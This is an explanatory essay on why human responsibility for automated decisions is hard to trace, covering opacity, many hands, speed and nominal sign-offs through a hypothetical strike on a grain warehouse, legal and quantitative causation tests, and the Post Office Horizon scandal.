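# How human responsibility for automated decisions becomes hard to trace: opacity, distribution, speed and nominal human roles

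## What it means to see a human cause behind an automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help officials make, decisions that affect people, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, stop a benefit, sell a block of shares or strike a building. Machines make few of these decisions alone. Engineers build the software, managers buy it, operators feed it data, and very often someone signs off at the end. The decision chain is the whole sequence of human and machine steps from first data to final action. When the outcome is bad, investigators and the people harmed want to know who in the chain caused it, but they may not be able to find out, even when many people were involved.

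Two statements to the US Congress in 2026 show how far apart views on this are. On 30 April, Senator Jacky Rosen asked Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, whether a human would always be in the loop when the military uses AI for lethal targeting. He replied that "we follow the law, and humans make decisions", and when she pressed him, that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026, transcript). On 16 September, Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* hearing in the House of Representatives that an approval button does not demonstrate control. She looked instead to what information and how much time an operator has, and whether the operator can challenge the machine (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can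 authenticate, critics warn*).

Hegseth and Mysyshyn could both be right, because Hegseth was talking about who has the authority to decide and Mysyshyn about what a person needs for that authority to be meaningful. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief on the war in Ukraine, defines a "human-in-the-loop" system as one that can select targets but can apply force only with human authorization. An officer who authorizes a strike without examining it still satisfies that definition.

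### Four conditions

Legible human causation is the condition in which an outsider can identify a person whose informed choice made a difference to the outcome. The phrase has no settled literature behind it, so the definition is a working one. It comes to four conditions:

1. Identification: an outsider can name a particular person who made the choice, and not just a department or a procedure.
2. Understanding: that person knew enough about what they were deciding, and about the material in front of them, to judge it.
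3. Opportunity: the person had a real chance to choose otherwise.
4. Demonstrable influence: the choice made a difference to the outcome, and somebody can show this afterwards.

Suppose a caseworker stops a disability payment because the medical letter in the file is out of date. Her name is on the decision, she read the letter, and she could have asked for a newer one. A tribunal can tell from her note that the payment would have continued if she had. It may well think she was wrong, but it can easily see that she made the decision.

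Understanding and opportunity are old requirements, which philosophers usually discuss as knowledge and control. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) names both as normal conditions of responsibility that people working with AI less obviously meet. Identification and proof have more to do with what an outsider can find out. Somebody may cause a harm knowingly and freely but leave no trace, so nobody can see the human cause. Conversely, a signature can make a person look like the cause of something that would have happened without them.

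It can be difficult to prove even that a machine contributed to a decision. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion article critical of military AI, that the US government was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and answered that it could not determine whether AI had played any part. If that account is accurate, investigators also could not establish who, if anyone, had relied on AI.

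In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas in an interview that after a mistaken strike, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it. An officer could meet that standard without following the arithmetic inside a neural network, but would still need to know something about where the output came from and how often such outputs are wrong.

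### Kinds of responsibility

People who argue about who is "responsible" for an automated decision often mean different things by the word. Porter and colleagues, who build on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish causal responsibility, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Disputes about automation also concern who owes an explanation and who bears the consequences, and these should be listed separately.

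| Kind | Meaning | A case in which it comes apart from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The person's act was one of the causes of the outcome. | A clerk correctly copies an address from a file that someone else falsified, and police raid the wrong house. The clerk is a cause and did nothing wrong. |
| Moral blame | The person deserves criticism for the act. | A manager installs a scoring tool that he knows treats sick claimants unfairly, in a country whose law permits it. He deserves blame and owes no damages. |
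| Legal liability | A court can impose a penalty or an order to pay. | A delivery firm that chose and trained its drivers with care must still pay when one of them negligently hits a cyclist. |
| Answerability | The person owes an explanation. | A new minister must explain to parliament an error that her predecessor's staff made. |
| Accountability | The person faces consequences. | A navy removes a captain after a collision, before any inquiry has found him at fault. |

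Causal responsibility is the easiest of these to establish. For Porter and colleagues, an actor is causally responsible if it is a cause of the event, even if it is not the only or most important one. They suggest a formal test for this, which is one of several ways to measure a person's contribution. By that standard, nearly everyone in a decision chain is causally responsible, and so is the software. But no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues say it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. So only people or institutions can be blamed or held liable.

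The kinds of responsibility also differ in how much they depend on the four conditions. Blame requires both understanding and opportunity. A company can be liable even when no court can single out an employee, and answerability requires little more than holding the relevant office. It therefore matters which kind an official means. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the person operating an AI tool and that person's superiors, not the software, must answer for using it lawfully. This assigns duties clearly, but it does not establish that any given operator understood the tool's output or could have refused it.

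Porter and colleagues' criterion is that the duties of a role should be practically achievable, given the person's capabilities and the support available. Their example of a failure is a car that requires its human driver to take over instantly. Assigning that duty in a manual does not make the driver any better able to perform it. Philosophers dispute whether such arrangements leave a true responsibility gap, a case in which blame seems fitting but no person meets the conditions for it.

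### A running example

In a hypothetical war between two states, a program scores 200 buildings in a border district from 0 to 100 on how likely each is to hold ammunition. An analyst nominates a warehouse with a score of 94. A military lawyer reviews the nomination under the law of armed conflict, and a commander approves it. An aircraft destroys the warehouse, which held grain.

Real chains are longer, but four steps are enough to show how a human cause disappears from view. "Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer that also uses a fictional attack, has six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment after the strike.

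In one version of the case, an investigator can see the human cause. The analyst opens the satellite images behind the warehouse's score and sees covered trucks at the loading bay. She notes that grain merchants use the same trucks, and nominates the warehouse anyway. She had an afternoon to decide, and had turned down three other high-scoring buildings that week. The file records all this, along with the fact that nothing reaches the lawyer unless she nominates it. The strike was still a mistake, but the investigator can say with some confidence that her judgment put the warehouse on the list, so responsibility for the mistake can be traced to her.

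Now suppose the analyst sees only the number 94. She cannot tell whether it came from the trucks, the shape of the roof or a mislabeled photograph in the training data, so she does not really know what she is agreeing to. When investigators arrive a month later, the contractor has replaced the model and nobody kept the old version. This is opacity, the condition in which people cannot understand, inspect or reconstruct how a step produced its output. Here it keeps the analyst from understanding the number before the decision and the investigators from reconstructing it afterward, even though the records name everyone involved.

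Distribution works differently. In this version of the case, the analyst has her images back, but the work is divided more finely. One team labeled the training photographs, and another chose the score at which a building appears on the analyst's screen. The analyst checked only that the warehouse matched its description. The lawyer took the building's identification as settled and considered only the likely harm to civilians nearby, and the commander relied on the lawyer. Each of them can truthfully say that somebody else decided the building was an ammunition store. The investigator's first difficulty is identifying whose decision it was, because too many people were involved. This is an example of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any individual responsible when many people each contributed a part. Porter and colleagues regard AI as an especially bad case of it.

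Speed can take away a person's opportunity to review a decision. If the lawyer knows the law, has a complete file for each nomination and holds a veto, but 80 nominations arrive in an hour, she has 45 seconds for each. When a file takes ten minutes to read, she has no real chance to use her formal veto well.

The commander has the whole evening, a clear file and formal authority to say no. But his headquarters sends every nomination he refuses to a second officer, who approves anything with a score above 90, so the warehouse burns whatever he decides. He has a nominal human role, a position with formal authority over a decision but little or no influence on it. He can meet the tests of identification, understanding and opportunity and still make no difference to the outcome, even though his signature is probably the first thing an investigator will find.

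Each mechanism also weakens conditions other than the one it affects first. An analyst who sees only a score has no grounds for refusing it, so opacity reduces her opportunity to refuse as well as her understanding. A lawyer with 45 seconds understands very little of what she reads. The Cipher Brief describes the combination in Ukraine, where the volume of targets and the tempo of fighting can remove the conditions that made human-in-the-loop safeguards meaningful, so that speed in effect turns a real role into a nominal one. The mechanisms are still worth separating because they need different remedies. A better explanation of the score would help the analyst but not the commander, while more time would help the lawyer but not an analyst who has only the number 94 to look at.

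### Why decision-support systems belong to the subject

The program in the example is a decision-support system, software that gathers, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. Much of the public argument about military AI has instead concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. So has the main American policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas notes that "appropriate" is open to interpretation. The directive works in part by defining levels of autonomy for weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and a program that only ranks buildings and fires nothing has no place on such a scale.

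In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a serious omission. They think decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because of a flawed presumption that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgment intact. They argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In the invented chain, for example, the analyst can reject the warehouse, but she never considers the buildings that the program kept off her screen. She no longer asks what is in the district, only whether there is any reason to say no to number 94.

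Staff officers, maps and radar have always filtered what commanders see, but a commander can ask a staff officer why the warehouse came first on the list and discipline him if the answer is poor. A software score can't be held to account in this way, so when software takes over the officer's work, the chain loses a person who could have explained that step. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, draws a broader distinction. It argues that a fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision a human has already made, and that most earlier tools only supplied information to a human who then reached a conclusion at human speed, whereas AI reaches the verdict itself. That is too strong for decision support, where a person still gives the verdict, at least formally.

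The replacement is well under way. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, in a video that Lyngaas describes. Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Stanley said people previously did this across eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to the next by hand. Much of that work must have been tedious, but each transfer was also a point at which someone might have noticed an error, or at least left a record of handling it.

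Policy has begun to change, though not all in one direction. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states can meet conditions that include meaningful human control over every system their militaries use. Meaningful human control requires people to have real, informed influence over a system's actions, not just to be present. Human Rights Watch also explicitly demands that speed and scale stay within human cognitive capacities.

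The case for including decision support is simpler outside the military, because so many of the disputed decisions take that form. For example, a program flags a benefit claim as suspect and an official stops the payment, or a program rates a hospital stay as unnecessary and a company doctor signs the refusal. Some trading software acts by itself, but a study limited to such systems would leave out the official and the doctor, whose names are on the paperwork but whose influence on the result is in doubt.

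## How to test whether a person made a difference

It is hard to tell whether the official who stopped a benefit or the doctor who signed a refusal influenced the result, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had acted differently. Lawyers have an old test for this problem, and more recently computer scientists and engineers have tried to quantify a person's influence.

### The but-for test and its repair

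Under the but-for test, a person's conduct made a difference if the outcome would not have happened without it. As Robertson (2009) describes it, a court mentally replaces the defendant's conduct with conduct just careful enough not to be negligent, changes nothing else, and asks whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury. The haste of the military lawyer who has 45 seconds for a file that needs ten minutes made a difference if she would probably have refused the strike on the warehouse after reading for ten minutes. If the file held nothing to alarm her, her haste made no difference, even though the strike needed her approval.

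The but-for test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. Suppose a bank freezes an account whenever any one of three fraud officers reports it, and all three report the same account at the same moment. If any one of them had not reported it, the account would still have been frozen. By this test, none of the officers caused the freeze, which can't be right, since the account would have stayed open if nobody had reported it.

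The usual repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright, an American tort scholar, proposed it in 1985, building on work by Hart and Tony Honoré and by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. As *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) sets it out, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that is enough to produce the outcome but would not be enough without the act. For the first fraud officer, the set contains her report and the bank's rule that one report suffices. Together they are enough to freeze the account, and the rule alone is not, so her report is a cause. The same reasoning applies to her two colleagues' reports. The test works here because the investigator may leave the other reports out of the set, whereas the but-for test requires keeping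 them in.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* objects that the test looks precise but never defines "sufficient". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) fills this gap by expressing causal laws as equations. Someone still has to write the equations, but anyone can then use them to work out whether a given set of conditions fixes the outcome.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars thought Wright's NESS test an improvement on Hart and Honoré, and that no critic had undermined its central idea. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, claims that academics generally accept the test and that courts that know of it increasingly do too. He also separates causation from legal responsibility and final liability, so someone whose conduct was a NESS cause may owe nothing.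 Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that the move from the but-for test to looser standards, including the "causal set" idea in an influential restatement of American tort law, lets courts find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient by itself. The worry applies with some force to long decision chains, where an investigator who is free to choose the set can count almost anyone who handled the data as a cause.

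Many people in automated systems contribute to an outcome by failing to act. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it, so when a supervisor doesn't press the stop button, there is no act to remove when testing whether the supervisor made a difference. Wright argues in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that omissions can still be causes, usually because they leave out something needed by a process that would have prevented the result. A supervisor's failure to intervene can therefore count as a cause, provided that the stop button worked.

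### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test gives only a yes or a no. If a committee of eleven approves a policy by 11 votes to 0, each vote belongs to some sufficient set of six, so each member is a cause, just as each of the six majority voters would be after a 6–5 vote. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern find this too coarse and propose a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's own choice decided the outcome. Anyone who is not a cause scores 0.

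In the 11–0 vote, five other members would have to switch sides, making the count 6–5, before a member's own switch could reverse the result. So k is 5 and each member scores 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, no other vote has to change, so each of the six in the majority has k = 0 and scores 1. The five who voted against score 0.

The same formula distinguishes two ways of arranging approvals. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) illustrates them with a forest fire. If the wood is so wet that it takes both lightning and an arsonist's match to light it, the fire's value is the minimum of the two causes' values (1 if present, 0 if absent). If either cause is enough, the fire's value is the maximum. A chain of approvals in which anyone can veto works like the first case, and a redundant chain, in which any one approval is enough, works like the second.

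| Arrangement | Other changes needed (k) | Score of each person who approved |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 must approve, and do | 0 | 1 |
| All 10 must approve, and do | 0 | 1 |
| Any 1 of 3 is enough, and all approve | 2 | 1/3 |
| Any 1 of 10 is enough, and all approve | 9 | 1/10 |
| Majority of 11, vote 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority of 11, vote 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |

Adding approvers does not by itself reduce anyone's causal responsibility. If a ministry requires three signatures to cut off a benefit and then adds seven more, and every signatory has a veto, all ten score 1, because the scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. A person's score falls when someone else's approval could have replaced theirs. An investigator therefore needs to know how approvals combined in practice, since an organization chart may show a veto that staff know how to bypass. Whether people feel less responsible in larger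 groups is a separate question.

Engineers often want these scores to be low. Chockler and Halpern point out that if a component has a score of 1, its failure changes the result, so a designer who wants a fault-tolerant system should avoid such components. Redundancy among human approvers likewise keeps the work moving when one is ill or stubborn, but it also means that no single refusal can stop a bad decision.

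The formula is hard to apply to the commander in the warehouse example. By the but-for test he made no difference, since the second officer would have approved the strike anyway. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the investigator may imagine that Suzy did not throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, her throw is decisive and she scores 1. If the investigator rules this out because Billy never misses, one thing has to change before her throw is decisive (Billy must not throw), and she scores 1/2. By the same reasoning, the commander scores 1 if the investigator may imagine the second officer staying silent after the commander refuses, and 1/2 if not.

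He scores well above 0 either way, because his approval was the one that set the aircraft going. But that is weaker than demonstrable influence, and the but-for question reveals more about a person in his position. Halpern accepts that such results depend on the model and regards this as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model better describes the world, as lawyers already do. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies such models to joint work by people and AI systems, so the same argument over models will arise there.

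None of these scores depends on what the person knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the person's expected degree of responsibility across all the situations she considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

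A court may prefer to ask what someone should have known. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 based on what he knew, but high based on what he would have learned from the medical literature and a blood-pressure check. An insurer's doctor who signs refusals without opening the files would be in a similar position. Chockler and Halpern do not claim to settle moral responsibility, since their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had.

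### Influence over many decisions

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility applies to one decision whose facts are known. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that a system designer needs an average over many future decisions, some of them affected by chance. They also note that people and machines usually do interdependent work and seldom act as complete substitutes or complements. Their measure uses entropy (H), a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the toss of a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. H is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible results, where p is the probability of each.

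Human responsibility, in their sense, is the uncertainty left about the final action once everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended is known, divided by the total uncertainty about that action. For a person who receives a two-way recommendation Y and makes the final choice X, this becomes:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

A score of 0 means that the recommendation completely determines the choice. A score of 1 means that the choice is independent of it.

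Suppose a program recommends paying half of all insurance claims and refusing the other half. A claims officer follows 98% of the recommendations and departs at random from both kinds. Her decisions also split evenly, so H(X) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty about her decision is −(0.98 log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 log₂ 0.02), or about 0.14 bits, so her score is about 0.14. If she follows only 80%, the score is about 0.72. It rises quickly because even a one-in-five chance of departure makes her decisions much harder to predict.

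The example also shows the measure's main limit, which is that the score doesn't show whether anyone read the file or used judgment. If the officer ignores the program and tosses a coin for every claim, she scores 1, the maximum. Douer and Meyer's model assumes that no noise arises inside the combined system, so it credits all the remaining uncertainty to the human, even when that uncertainty comes from chance. If she always does the opposite of what the program recommends, she scores 0, because its output still determines hers. An expert who studies each file and finds that an excellent program was right every time also scores 0.

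Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to engage to an operator. They assumed the operator was perfectly rational and knew how good the system was. When the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share fell below 20%. At more than three times as good, it was close to 0. The results were the same whether the operator had to authorize each attack or only had the power to stop it, although the model ignores time pressure.

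### What happened in the laboratory

Real operators are less rational than the model assumes, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested it on students at Tel Aviv University. The participants played quality-control workers and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed them how a classification system had classified the item. They gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

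The first experiment had 60 participants. Half judged rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and the other half judged easier ones. Everyone worked with a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and an accurate one, which classified 87% correctly. Participants did 100 trials with each, the first 50 mainly for practice. In the second experiment, 30 new participants judged the hard rectangles with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One system gave errors the same weights as the participants did. The other put so much weight on avoiding missed defects that it flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of good ones.

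| Participants' task | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Perceived share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

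The theoretical share is what a fully rational participant would score, the measured share is based on what participants did, and the perceived share is how participants rated their own contribution in a questionnaire. The correlation was 0.98 between theoretical and measured shares and 0.943 between measured and perceived shares. These correlations are limited evidence that the shares agree, because they compare only six pairs of averages, and two sets of numbers can rise and fall together while remaining far apart. People with the hard task and a good system had a measured share of 46% but a theoretical share of 12%, and the gap appeared again in the second experiment.

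Douer and Meyer attribute the gap to overconfidence. These participants relied too much on their own eyes and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Their larger share of the decision made the decisions worse. The students were right to rely less on the system with different priorities, because its red light meant a defect only about half the time.

Participants' sense of their own contribution tracked the measured share fairly well, but it depended mostly on how good they thought the system was. They also rated another person in the same position about as responsible as themselves. Most of the participants were engineering undergraduates doing a simple task with immediate feedback, so the results may not apply to a targeting cell or a benefits office.

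*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. An alert there signals that a milk container is empty, and the control-room operator starts the automatic cleaning. About once a month, a faulty sensor in one of the 30 containers raises a false alert, and the detergent ruins whatever milk is left. Alerts are true 99.975% of the time. Wrongly flushing a container costs about 5,040 shekels on average, and checking one that turns out to be empty costs about 750 shekels in lost production. Given these figures, the operator should always obey the alert, even when he doubts it, and his calculated responsibility is 0.

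Douer and colleagues then described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and the factory had to discard about 2,000 liters of milk. A control-room operator thought that the man had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. There were only five respondents, but some of them had a fair point, because the supervisor in the story had filled the container half an hour before and the operator could have called him. The responsibility calculation allowed only for obeying the alert or climbing a ladder to look. On the factory's own figures, obeying an alert that the operator doubts carries an expected loss of about 11 shekels, so a phone call would have been worth making if it settled the matter and cost less than that. A responsibility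 of 0 is correct only if the model includes everything the operator could have done.

### Judging a single decision

Courts and inquiries mostly judge single events. In civil cases, courts treat a cause as certain if it is more probable than not, though the doctrine of comparative responsibility lets some courts divide damages by contribution. An entropy score is little help in judging a single event because calculating it requires a long run of decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two substitutes for cases in which a person made the final choice.

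One test measures the person's share of the information. It compares the probabilities she should have assigned using all her information with those she would have reached from the system's information alone and from her own alone. She scores 0 if the full estimate matches the system's, 1 if it matches her own, and 0.5 if both sources point to the same estimate. The warehouse analyst who has only the number 94 would score 0, and satellite images that changed her estimate would raise her score. But the score describes an ideal reasoner, and investigators can seldom observe the probabilities a real person had in mind.

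The other substitute measures how reasonable the action was. It compares the expected value of what the person did with that of the best action available, given what she knew at the time. The best action scores 1, and worse ones score closer to 0. Douer and Meyer have in mind cases like the Swiss bank UBS, which in 2011 reported losses of more than $2 billion from one trader's unauthorized deals. An inquiry found that UBS had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the two heads of the equities team resigned. If most such warnings are false and each takes hours to investigate, ignoring this one may have been fairly reasonable. But a high score would only be evidence against carelessness, and the inquiry would still have to determine whether acting on the warning would have stopped the trader in time.

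## Opacity: when nobody can understand or reconstruct the decision

Every test of whether a person made a difference to a decision requires knowing what the software showed her, how she interpreted it, and what it would have shown if an earlier step had gone differently. Opacity keeps these facts from the people who need them. Most writing on opacity concerns neural networks, but one of the worst miscarriages of justice in British history arose from ordinary accounting software.

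### Four sources of opacity

The best-known source of opacity is the complexity of the model. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a huge number of weights, which are numbers set by training and not chosen by a programmer. An engineer could print every weight in the program that scored the warehouse and still be unable to explain why the warehouse got 94 and not 60. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice when an expert could follow any one part but there are too many connections to check, or when the developer retrains it every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. It is opaque in principle when nobody, including the developer, is in a position to understand it. One of their examples is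 a system that can rewrite its own program while it operates, so nobody can be certain afterward what code was running. They think virtually every model trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways. But the causes they list for opacity in principle include mathematics that nobody knows yet, so some of this opacity may be temporary.

Lack of expertise has a similar effect. Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 analysis Wood and Rebera draw on, calls it "opacity as technical illiteracy". A benefits official may act on a fraud-scoring formula they can't read, even if a statistician would find it simple. If the vendor's engineer later explains the formula to a tribunal, the official still didn't understand it when they acted on it.

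Deliberate secrecy can also make a decision opaque. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) mentions that companies often keep their systems closed for fear of losing a competitive advantage. The paper leaves this problem to regulators because it focuses on models that would remain puzzling even if the company published everything. But to a claimant who wants to know why her payment stopped, a secret three-line rule is as unreadable as a neural network. The difference is that somebody chose to keep the rule secret and could release it.

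The fourth source of opacity is missing records. If nobody recorded that a program ran, which version ran, or what data went in, an investigator cannot reconstruct its decision, even if the program is simple and published. Neither better-trained users nor a more transparent model would fix this.

These sources of opacity can combine. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes what happens when a government institution closed to outsiders uses an AI model that even its users can't see into. National security agencies classify much of what they do, and US courts largely defer to them. If these agencies also rely on opaque models, Congress and inspectors general have trouble checking their decisions, and the officials responsible can't fully understand how they reached those decisions. Deeks expects this to make it harder to assign fault for an unlawful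 or foolish policy, because someone must also work out who is responsible for the algorithm's errors.

Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book on the subject in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, writes that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially when a private contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, or whether intelligence officers used AI to write an important report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel also doubts that agencies need as much secrecy as they claim. After Congress required a declassification review of major opinions from the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, the public learned a good deal about programs that the government had long hidden.

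### Before the decision and after it

Before a decision, opacity keeps the user from foreseeing errors. Because she sees an output without its basis, she can't tell which conditions make the system fail, so she doesn't know when to distrust it or where not to use it. Wood and Rebera point out that the usual precaution, restricting a system to settings where it works well, is hard to apply when nobody knows what mistakes it could make or why.

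Experience can partly make up for this. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder object recognition in Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets in imagery, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. An analyst who knew this could discount a detection in the desert without understanding how the model produced it, but the knowledge would not help her with a kind of error that nobody had seen before.

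After a decision, an investigator may be unable to apply the but-for test. Suppose a contractor mislabeled some photographs of grain stores as ammunition depots, and the warehouse then scored 94. To find out whether the mistake changed the score, she would have to correct the labels, retrain the model and score the warehouse again, which takes the original data, the original training method and a lot of computing time. Training usually involves some randomness, so she might need many runs to estimate the probability that the mistake made a difference. If the score stayed at 94 every time, the mislabeling made no difference and she should look elsewhere, perhaps at whoever decided that 94 was enough. If she can't run the experiment, the contractor and the person who set the threshold can each truthfully say that nobody has shown that their actions affected the decision.

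### The Post Office Horizon case

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Defects in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran them, and some went to prison or lost everything they had. Some took their own lives, as Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal*.

A change in the law of evidence made the prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors relying on a computer's records to prove that it was working properly. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, and criminal courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, the Post Office had told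 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, in a 1995 letter that it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate.

In theory a defendant could rebut the presumption. The barrister Paul Marshall, in *Naivety of computer evidence leaves door ajar for more miscarriages of justice*, describes the case of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster tried for theft. She could see that her accounts did not balance, but not why. The prosecution taunted her for failing to identify any fault in her terminal. The jury concluded that only theft could explain the shortfall and convicted her. It took ten years to establish that the cause was almost certainly a bug. Marshall accuses the Post Office of knowing that operators could not see every bug and of hiding this from the court. He traces the presumption to two mistaken beliefs in Law Commission reports of the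 1990s: that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them.

Most software works most of the time, but the presumption can still mislead a court, because a court never sees a random sample of what the software does. Imagine 10,000 branches in which, each year, 10 subpostmasters steal a large sum and a bug creates a large false shortfall in 50 other branches. The software is right about 99.5% of the branches, but only 10 of the 60 shortfalls come from theft, so a court that treats a shortfall as proof of theft will be wrong five times out of six. These figures are invented. The defendants needed the real ones, which nobody outside Fujitsu and the Post Office could easily have found, and the Post Office, which was prosecuting them, was best placed to know.

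Horizon was therefore opaque mostly because of secrecy and the expertise needed to understand it. Nothing about the software was beyond human understanding, and in 2019 the High Court found, in a case led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, that it contained defects that could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to prevent that finding, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

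Counts of the people affected differ because some cover prosecutions and others convictions, and because the Post Office was not the only prosecutor. Computer Weekly's *Post Office inquiry must examine rule on IT evidence* gives 736 people prosecuted by the Post Office itself over 15 years, while Lloyd gives around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions in total. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed convictions in bulk. By 23 October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people whose convictions the Act had quashed, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026). Many more people lost money without facing a court. Over 14,000 claimants had received about £1.7 billion in compensation by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation,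 Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

In this case, opacity led the courts to blame the wrong people. An auditor who found £10,000 missing could connect only one person to the money, and the law required the court to assume that the machine was sound. The roles of the engineers who wrote the faulty code and the managers who kept prosecuting were much harder to see.

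Finding the people responsible has been slow. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, concentrates on the human impact of the misuse of computer evidence. One former general counsel of the Post Office, who lives in Australia, declined to give oral evidence, and the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, said he had no adequate means of compelling her. He did have her written statement and many documents from the time to compare it with. The Solicitors Regulation Authority has since referred her for disciplinary proceedings over her alleged failure to cooperate fully, and the police are still investigating the wider scandal.

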